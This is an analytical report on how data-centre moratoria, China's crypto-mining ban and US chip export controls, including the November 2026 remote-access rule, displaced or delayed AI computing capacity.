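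MDEQ has been stricter about water. In August it accused MZX Tech of starting construction in Southaven without the necessary permits, which carries a maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. The company told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to invest there.

The court had not ruled on the injunction when it issued the October decisions, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. Delay helps xAI because the turbines can keep running, and each group that retires leaves fewer for an injunction to stop. A similar delay had already ended the opponents' appeals in Memphis, which the local air pollution board dismissed as moot in December 2025, although several members had serious concerns about the county's decisions. In Southaven, the NAACP could still seek fines for past violations after the last temporary turbine leaves.

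## Construction pauses and mining bans: where the capacity went

As with xAI's turbines in Southaven, it is unclear whether a boom next to a restricted area comes from projects that moved there or from growth across the industry. An analyst can separate the two by comparing the restricted area, its neighbour, and a similar place too far away to receive the restricted area's projects.

Suppose a city adds 100 MW of data centres a year until it pauses permits, then adds only 20. Its neighbour's yearly additions rise from 10 MW to 60. The city now adds 80 MW a year less and the neighbour 50 MW more, so at most 50 of the missing 80 MW moved next door. If a distant region's yearly additions also rose by 30 MW, the neighbour's would probably have risen by about 30 without the pause, and the estimate falls to 20.

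Regional totals can't show what happened to a particular project. For that, someone has to follow the developer, the customer and the site.

| Fate of the project | What to look for | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The developer sells the land or withdraws the application, and its customer doesn't take similar space elsewhere | Lost |
| Moved | The same developer or customer builds similar capacity outside the area | Little or none, apart from lost time |
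| Delayed | The application stays on file and proceeds after the pause | Later |
| Re-powered | The site goes ahead with its own generators instead of a grid connection | Little or none |

It is hardest to prove that a restriction stopped a project, because developers also abandon projects when they run out of money or can't find a customer. Many also apply in several places when they will build only one data centre.

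### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when it had roughly 1,000 MW of capacity. Data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity by 2020, and the government was worried about its climate targets. The government kept to its pause, but projects that already had approval continued to open, and by 2024 it counted more than 1,400 MW, an increase of about 40%.

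Approvals are a better measure of the pause's effect. In the five years to 2020, Singapore's government approved 14 data centres on state industrial land, with a total of 768 MW, or about 150 MW a year. In 2022 it replaced the pause with a competition for a small quota, open only to very efficient designs. The winners, announced in July 2023, were Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. They shared about 80 MW. At the earlier rate, Singapore would have approved about 460 MW from 2021 to 2023, roughly 380 MW more than it did.

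Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021, according to the research firm DC Byte. By 2024 the firm's total was about 1,600 MW, but only a few hundred megawatts were running and the rest was planned or under construction. Displacement from Singapore could explain most of the running capacity, which was about as large as Singapore's shortfall, but not plans several times that size. Johor also had cheap land and power, demand for AI computing was rising across Asia, and Chinese tenants had their own reasons to rent there.

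The companies' choices are stronger evidence that some capacity moved. Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and AirTrunk all won a share of Singapore's quota and also built data centres or bought land in Johor, which suggests that they treated Singapore and Johor as one market. Most of Johor's growth came after Singapore formally lifted its pause, so the small quotas probably pushed more capacity there than the pause did.

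Singapore has since loosened its limits. In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition for at least 200 MW. The policy succeeded in protecting Singapore's own grid. Its effect on the climate is less clear, because Malaysia burns much more coal for electricity than Singapore, which generates almost all its power from gas. A data centre that moved to Johor could easily cause more emissions than it would have in Singapore.

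### Dublin: a closed grid and a rising load

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge data-centre applications by whether the local grid had room and whether the site could generate its own power or reduce its demand on request. Most Irish data centres are around Dublin, where the grid was already short of capacity. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, then indicated that it would connect hardly any new data centres there before 2028.

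Irish data centres used about 4,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2021 and about 7,000 in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. That is an average draw of about 460 MW in 2021 and 800 MW in 2024. EirGrid could close its queue while use rose by three-quarters because it had already signed contracts for about 1,800 MW. Data centres with a contract could keep adding servers for years without asking for a new connection.

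Developers without a contract asked the national gas network to supply generators on their own sites, which would have let the data centres run without drawing on Dublin's electricity grid. In 2022 the government objected that data centres with no grid connection, running mainly on their own fossil fuels, were against national policy. After that, relying on gas was risky but still possible.

In December 2025, more than two years before 2028, the regulator published a new connection policy that replaced the near-closure with conditions. On-site power had been a way around the restriction, and the new policy made it a requirement for connecting. A new data centre must have generators or storage, on its site or nearby, that match the demand it asks for and are available to the electricity market. It must also cover 80% of its yearly use with new renewable power in Ireland, though it has several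 years to reach that level.

It is harder to estimate how much capacity left Ireland. Dublin has no neighbouring market like Johor, and projects that went abroad would be spread across cities such as London and Frankfurt, where data-centre capacity was growing anyway.

### Texas: two pauses, one of them over

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection to the state's main grid. Regulators had to complete it "before any data center project moves forward", according to the press release *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). In the letter ordering the audit, the Office of the Texas Governor (2026) explained that some data centres had failed to answer a compulsory survey about their water and power use.

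The pause was narrower than described in the press release. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large power users. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on, as ERCOT (2026) told the state's utility commission. Data centres already in operation were unaffected, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Sites that generated all their own power could still proceed under the August order because they did not need ERCOT's approval. Within days, Lahoti and Suazo (2026), in *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*, told developers that the question was increasingly how much grid power a project would need at all.

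Estimates of what Texas had paused differ by a factor of more than 70, because they count projects at different stages.

| What the figure counts | Capacity |
|---|---|
| All large requests in ERCOT's queue in August, about 90% from data centres | 474 GW |
| Projects that ERCOT excluded from Batch Zero in September | 302.2 GW |
| Projects in the study's second tier | 127.9 GW |
| Projects in its top tier | 66.4 GW |
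| Data-centre demand that the pause could delay, in BloombergNEF's estimate | 49.8 GW |
| Projects that needed only permission to switch on | 6.6 GW |

Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports 474 GW in the August queue. That is more than five times the state's record demand, and developers could never have built all of it. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* quotes the chair of the utility commission as saying in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". It also gives ERCOT's three tiers, which add up to more than 474 GW and so can't simply be parts of the August queue.

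BloombergNEF's figure, reported in POWER's *Batch Zero*, is nearly a fifth of the data-centre capacity under development in the United States. It measures demand that might move more slowly through the approval process, and much of that demand was years from opening. The last row comes closest to measuring the computing capacity that Texas held back. Utility Dive reports that 17 large loads, mostly data centres, had passed every other check and were due to come online later in 2026. They would take about five years to reach 6.6 GW, which is about 1.3 GW in the first year if they grew evenly. A pause of a few months therefore held back perhaps 1 GW of working capacity, and probably less.

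Seven weeks later, on 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), to halt data-centre permits until ERCOT completed its audit. The halt had no fixed end date (The National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). An on-site gas plant needs an air permit, so developers could no longer avoid the grid pause by filing a new permit application for a self-powered site.

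TCEQ's compliance was mixed. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, says in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* that its staff checked the state's air-permit records daily and saw no approvals of gas plants for data centres for almost two months. But in October the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits were still going through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. TCEQ said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications so that staff would see each one. The two findings don't conflict because they concern different permits.

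On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centres on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how the projects would affect their communities. TCEQ was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after the halt began.

The audit was not finished. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that TCEQ had heard it was complete, but ERCOT said it would not be complete until 10 December, according to ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*. ERCOT had collected answers from 93% of 465 projects, which it considered enough for a meaningful analysis. But it had not finished reviewing them, and Abbott's September letter had made the permits wait for that review. Many of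 the answers were also poor. ABC13 reports preliminary figures in which 63% of projects with medium loads could not say whether they would supply all their own power.

Public Citizen and FracTracker believe the timing was related to the election. The dates fit, and a governor with two months left in office had little other reason to rush. TCEQ says it had received the notice it was waiting for. Either way, the permit halt ended before its own condition was met.

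The grid pause appears to have lasted longer. Some reports in November said Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects, but the National Law Review had found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed approvals. ERCOT's two audit reports are due on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. As of early December, a large data centre in Texas can again get a permit for its own gas plant, but one that depends on the grid apparently still has to wait.

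### How much Texas capacity changed its power source

Cleanview counted permits for 2.9 GW of new on-site gas plants for data centres in the first few days after permitting resumed. That brought the permitted total to 24 GW, of which only about 3 GW was operating or under construction. Another 38 applications were pending, and Cleanview expected TCEQ to approve 6 to 10 GW of them before Hinojosa takes office in January. Cleanview has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check its permit count against the state's records.

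The August pause did not force all 24 GW of projects off the grid. Nexus Data Centers, which is building a campus for Anthropic south of Dallas, got its first gas permit in June 2025, more than a year before the pause. Many developers had chosen gas because a grid connection already took too long. To show that the pause made a project switch from the grid to gas, an analyst would need an application for a grid connection from before August and an application for a gas plant on the same site afterwards.

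A permit halt has most effect on projects like Nexus, where construction is well under way but only part of the power has a permit. The permit covers about 490 MW, less than a third of the 1.6 GW that the Wall Street Journal reported for the campus, and the site will have no utility connection. Cleanview sees no way for the second permit to arrive before the change of governor, so a new moratorium could leave much of the campus without power. In Shackelford County, Vantage Data Centers is putting up ten buildings for OpenAI with a permit for less than half the power they need, but its supplier's second application, for 2.6 GW, is further along than the one for Nexus.

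SpaceX took a larger risk near Brownsville. It received a permit in November for 35 mobile turbines totalling about 750 MW, but satellite images show that it had already started installing them, according to Cleanview. A halt on permits does not delay developers who start work without one.

### China's mining ban and the missing miners

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining shows that displaced capacity can also be hidden. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to make vast numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and they earn new coins when a guess is right. The chips are useless for training AI models, but they need a lot of power, as AI data centres do, and their global network produces unusually good data.

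Chinese leaders called for a crackdown in May 2021, provinces closed mines through June, and a national notice in September confirmed the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published monthly estimates of each country's share of Bitcoin's computing power:

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
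| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| September 2021 | 22% | – | – |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

Most of the increase in the American and Kazakh shares by August came from the fall in the global total, rather than from machines moving there. If China's 46% had disappeared and nobody else had added any machines, the American share would have risen from 17% to 31%, and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 15%. Only the last few percentage points required additional machines. By January 2022 the whole network was larger than before the ban, so more of the growth reflected added machines, although some of these came straight from the factory and had never been in China.

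The zero is harder to interpret. Miners usually join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and shares out the coins. Each machine's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, normally shows the pool which country it is in. Cambridge collected country totals from a few pools that agreed to take part, covering roughly a third of the network, and assumed that the rest was spread across countries in the same way. A miner in Sichuan who connected through a proxy, a relay computer in another country, would therefore count as foreign.

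A separate measure shows that most Chinese miners did switch off at first. Bitcoin's total computing power can be estimated without IP addresses, from how quickly the network solves its puzzles. It fell from about 180 exahashes per second (EH/s, or 10^18 guesses a second) in May to about 90 EH/s in early July. That drop of about half is close to China's former share. If the miners had only hidden behind proxies, the total would have stayed up.

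But China probably did not go from having no miners in August to having a fifth of the world's in September. The September share was about 30 EH/s. If a typical machine of the time used 60 joules for every 10^12 guesses, that meant about 1.8 GW of equipment, and nobody could have installed so much in secret in a month. Cambridge's researchers thought that many miners had carried on, or restarted, behind foreign proxies and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The fall in June was mostly real, but much of the jump in September probably came from hidden miners becoming visible again.

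On the same assumption, China had about 4 GW of mining in April 2021, so the ban removed most of it for a few weeks and perhaps half of it for longer. By October 2025 the mining-data firm Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14%, according to Reuters. The network had grown to about 1,100 EH/s by then, and newer machines used perhaps 20 to 30 joules for the same work. China's 14% would therefore draw between 3 and 4.6 GW, about as much as before the ban. The ban was a partial success if its purpose was to reduce China's importance to Bitcoin, but most or all of the electricity saving had gone.

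Later attempts to map the industry have had a different weakness. Cambridge's 2025 report on mining relied on a survey of companies, and those mining illegally are unlikely to respond. An inspector looking for banned AI computing would also lack a public puzzle, like the one miners solve, from which to work out the world total.

### Local pauses and what happens when they end

In the United States, most pauses on data centres are local and short. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites the news site Heatmap, which counted more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres. The count includes permanent rules, so the number of moratoria is smaller.

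Developers should find it easy to relocate when they have to move only a few miles. Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026) reports that developers are finding ways to go ahead outside local jurisdiction. When Minneapolis adopted a six-month pause, council member Linea Palmisano predicted that investors would take their business elsewhere, according to Fox 9's *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council*. But the pause exempted downtown data centres of less than 350,000 square feet (about 32,500 square metres), so some investors could have stayed.

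Developers may not need to move their projects to avoid losing time to a short pause. WIBC's *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote* reports an Indianapolis councillor's argument that developers would use his city's pause, planned to last until the end of 2027, to draw up their blueprints. If design work takes a year anyway, a developer who does it during a one-year pause loses almost no time.

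Memphis chose a very short pause. On 20 October 2026, a longer moratorium failed in its council on a 6–6 vote, and the council passed a 135-day pause instead. Counted from the vote, the pause ends on 4 March 2027. Some council members said they had received the substitute too late to read it. Mother Jones' *Memphis wants to be the “Digital Delta.” Its residents want to breathe* (2026) gives the length of the failed moratorium as 18 months, while CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* gives it as a year.

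The 135-day pause is meant to complement a 90-day study that the mayor had ordered. If both started together, the council would have about six weeks after the study to write and pass new rules. The longer version would have given the council time to adopt permanent zoning and require developers to disclose more, but would not have stopped any data centre already running. The difference between the two versions was small for xAI's existing sites in Memphis.

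In July, Nashville's council passed new zoning rules and a moratorium at the same meeting. The rules ban the largest data centres and keep others away from schools, hospitals and zoos, according to Montesinos's *Metro Council passes data center restrictions, moratorium amid Nashville Zoo concerns*. The moratorium blocked permits until 1 December, including those of DC Blox, which had just bought land beside the city's zoo. The zoo said it would use the time to try to stop the project permanently. Meanwhile, DC Blox reduced the plan on its website from two buildings to one.

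Community groups asked for an extension as the pause ran out. They wanted better enforcement and monitoring, and a Sierra Club representative warned of "paper tiger regulations", according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation*. The council had just held the first of three votes on a bill that would make operators plan and guarantee the eventual dismantling of their sites. DC Blox was disputing whether the July rules applied to it, since its project was already in progress when the council passed them.

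Other cities have renewed their pauses:

| City | Original pause | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days | 18 October 2027 |
| Lexington, Kentucky | Until autumn 2026 | 31 October 2027 |
| Marietta, Georgia | Six months | 31 December 2027 |

Renewal has legal limits. American courts often accept a moratorium of up to about 12 months as reasonable and look harder at longer ones, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). If a city promises a study and never does it, the pause starts to look like a permanent ban, which a court would almost certainly strike down. Marietta's pause will have lasted 18 months by the end of 2027, so the city would have a stronger case if it had finished some work by then.

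### If the pause was for writing rules

Supporters of these moratoria can fairly object that megawatts are the wrong measure. Aton reports that officials mostly design local pauses to gain time to write standards. Such a pause succeeds if better rules are in force when it ends, even if every waiting project then goes ahead. The old rules often needed replacing. Aurora, Illinois, had no zoning category for data centres, so for years it approved them as warehouses, without a public hearing.

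By this standard Nashville did fairly well, because it had its main rules from the start. Singapore's pause led to an efficiency test for new data centres, and Dublin's led to a requirement that they provide their own power. Texas did worse on permits, because TCEQ started approving gas plants before ERCOT had published its findings from the audit, so neither the public nor the legislature could use them first.

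According to WHQR's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026), North Carolina does not let local governments make the existing zoning of a piece of land more restrictive. Charlotte's council is therefore waiting for the state legislature to change the law in 2027. If the legislature doesn't, the moratorium's extra 11 months will have achieved very little.

Not every place needs a pause to write rules. Davidson County, also in North Carolina, rejected a moratorium in October and adopted limits on noise, water and power use the same evening, after months of staff work, according to WHQR's *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium* (2026). This was easier because no developer had yet applied. Where applications are already on file, a developer may get its permit under the old rules while officials are still writing the new ones, which is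 the best argument for a moratorium. But a moratorium only works if the new rules cover the projects that waited, and DC Blox is contesting that point in Nashville.

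## Limits on exports of AI chips to China, 2022 to 2026

American limits on selling AI chips to China have been in force since October 2022, longer than any other restriction on AI compute. Most local pauses on data centres last months. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes two aims of the limits. The first is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. The second is to curtail its access to the computing that depends on those chips. A Chinese company can defeat the second aim without importing any chips by renting American ones in Malaysia.

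The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the limits. A restricted chip can reach a Chinese company because the government relaxed the rule or because someone evaded it. Arguments about whether the limits "worked" often mix these two causes.

### Performance limits and the chips built to fit them

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. The first rule, of 7 October 2022, set the equivalent of a 4,800 TPP limit, but only for chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

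NVIDIA made the A800 and H800 for China. They could calculate as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at a reduced rate of 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that made up for the slower links.

In October 2023 BIS replaced its connection speed test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The new test made it harder to replace one banned chip with several small, efficient ones. BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries because chips were reaching China through intermediaries.

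NVIDIA then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400. Its TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster. Inference depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was far better at it than one would expect from its TPP.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales and led the company to write off about $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August NVIDIA agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, partly over suspicions that it contained tracking or remote shut-off features. Sales did not recover, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

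| Chip | TPP | Compared with the H100 | Direct sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 32% | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 100% | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 15% | Allowed until April 2025, and under licence since that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 100% | Possible under licence since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 227% | Not allowed |

### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

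The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious restriction on chip exports and had the least effect. BIS published it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and it required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the main exceptions. Buyers in eighteen allied countries could import chips without a licence, and buyers in many other countries could get licences until their country reached a cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, needed no licence.

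Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, so a worldwide limit on AI chips stayed in American export law, unenforced, for 18 months.

The decision also left rented computing largely unrestricted. In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers to treat training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a red flag, because it could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS did not require a licence for other rented computing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing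 to the user.

### The H200: 879,000 approvals and few deliveries

In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20 his administration had blocked in April. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS would review applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and it limited the number of each chip a company could send to China to half the number it sold to American customers. The government would take 25% of the sales, which it could collect as an import tariff because the chips are made in Taiwan and would enter the United States for testing.

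The rule allowed chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, only just qualified. The government apparently set this limit to fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 NVIDIA had designed chips to fit the limits.

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence data that the government normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the export of 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) notes that some of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Four of the listed companies, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%.

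Most of the approved chips have not reached China. The released entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had been cleared to buy the H200 by May but had received none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. NVIDIA says it has since stopped them, in a statement quoted in Arora's *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

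Both governments probably contributed to the shortfall. NVIDIA describes its licences as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". The conditions also took time to settle. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department shared a draft of them with NVIDIA in early 2026, and NVIDIA passed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, which suggested changes. It is unclear whether the department accepted any. The department says consulting applicants is normal practice and that the final conditions protected national security. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to let the H200 in.

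The licence figures therefore show how far the American government was willing to relax the limit, but they are a poor guide to China's stock of chips. The fee also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. At $30,000 a chip, a 25% fee on all 879,000 chips would have raised about $6.6 billion.

### Diversion: the Megaspeed investigation

Some H200s reached buyers who could not have had a licence. A Chinese university with close ties to the army bought some in October 2026, although it was on an American export blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited by Khaleej Times. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that smuggled chips supply about 22% of China's AI computing power in 2026, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

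The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect that it diverted NVIDIA chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the criminal investigation is still open.

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. American agents and Singapore police later inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took over. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there, while Malaysia is examining whether anyone re-exported chips from its territory.

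Accounts differ on when NVIDIA stopped supplying Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments say that NVIDIA put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by NVIDIA's lawyer Tim Teter, NVIDIA decided in October 2025 to block sales. Teter also said that he may not have told NVIDIA's customers in Southeast Asia about the decision, so some of them may have kept selling equipment with NVIDIA chips to Megaspeed.

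Investigators can test a suspicion like this by comparing a company's chip purchases with the power capacity of its data centres. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Megaspeed has bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips. At $30,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, which would need very roughly 250 MW. Megaspeed planned one lease in Malaysia for 68.4 MW. The difference is not evidence of diversion on its own, because the company may have used other sites or resold chips lawfully. But working chips need a building with enough power, so inspectors can ask Megaspeed to show them the buildings where the chips are installed.

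### How much computing China rents abroad

Diversion is illegal, but the industry understood remote access to be a lawful way to use the same chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provided about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. The Institute for Progress put the share at 24% in October, according to Mint.

Rented chips make up a larger share of the capacity suitable for training leading models. ChinaTalk, which counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable, estimates that share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The 879,000 licensed chips, had they arrived, would have added at least 70% of that rented amount. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned those applications without acting on them.

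Most of the rented capacity that outsiders have located is in Johor, the Malaysian state where data centres multiplied after Singapore limited its own. Three sites there, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres, hold about 94% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants. The true concentration is probably lower, because Epoch AI looks for large sites. The tenants' identities are partly inferred. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from an unnamed company with "a leading short-form video platform", and ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

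ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they have changed a lot. In April it put the rented share at more than a third. The lower figure comes from a new model of China's total supply, not from Chinese companies giving up chips. In fact, the tracked sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

The estimates also imply a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents for China, if 1.2 million are a fifth of its compute. That is five times the 1.16 million reported for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Growth during 2026 explains some of the gap, and so do rented and smuggled chips, which ownership records mostly miss. Even so, an error in the total would change every share calculated from it.

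Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found some evidence in six leading models from four Chinese labs that the models had been trained on Blackwell chips, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200. ChinaTalk points out that the labs could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS finally restricted renting in an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The text made the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates publication to 19 November, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the same effective date. Every deadline in the rule runs from that day. BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November, and an Associated Press report in The Korea Times says instead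 that the rule took effect immediately on the 16th.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under the limit would take 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and a little over a year to reach 10^25. The limit is therefore low enough to keep a Chinese lab from training a leading model on a single cluster that needs no licence.

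The limit also applies to "linked data centres", which share work over a network. A lab could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at every site. To train one model across the sites, the lab would have to link them, and the rule counts digital links as well as physical ones. The operators might not know that their customer had linked the sites.

The rule applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, as well as computing that an intermediary provides for a covered company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when someone else uses rented chips to train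 a model for a covered company.

Chip suppliers must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier is therefore worse off if it asks no questions than if it asks and gets a clear answer, whereas ignorance would usually be an advantage.

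The duty to get a licence continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand installs chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese lab, the operator needs a licence at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so it could still soften the rule before the deadline.

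Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the chips, the parties and the destination. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, probably because the rule restores an older licence requirement for a group of countries that includes it.

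No licence is needed for chips used exclusively to run commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product a user sees. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that anyone relying on the exemption must tell BIS. The chips may rank, filter or suggest content but not generate it. The exemption could cover a great deal of hardware for ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations.

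The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow as written. A cluster used to recommend videos all year no longer qualifies if it is also used to train a chatbot for one week. But the tenant and operator hold the records that would show how the chips were used. Chris McGuire, a former US official, warned that a broad reading could create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through".

The rule regulates exports and does not cover computing inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips there without a licence. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. A separate part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. TSMC and Samsung reportedly paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi as a result.

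The legal basis for restricting rentals is uncertain. BIS now says that renting AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal in some cases since 2023, because a rule from that year banned exports "for an entity" in China. If so, operators could face penalties for deals they made while BIS was telling cloud companies that the rules did not cover such services. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claim contestable. Another firm, WilmerHale, notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed such a bill, but the Senate has not.

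### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk estimates how many months the rule could delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in large clusters. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than one month to the delay by the end of 2028. The share stopped depends on how much of the rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks through intermediaries. This share is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

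The figures below are invented to show how much the answer could vary. They assume that the three factors multiply.

| Enforcement | Rented compute covered | Licences granted | Leakage | Share stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 10% | 77% | About 8 months |
| Moderate | 95% | 20% | 30% | 53% | 5 to 6 months |
| Loose, with a broad recommender exemption | 50% | 50% | 40% | 15% | 1 to 2 months |

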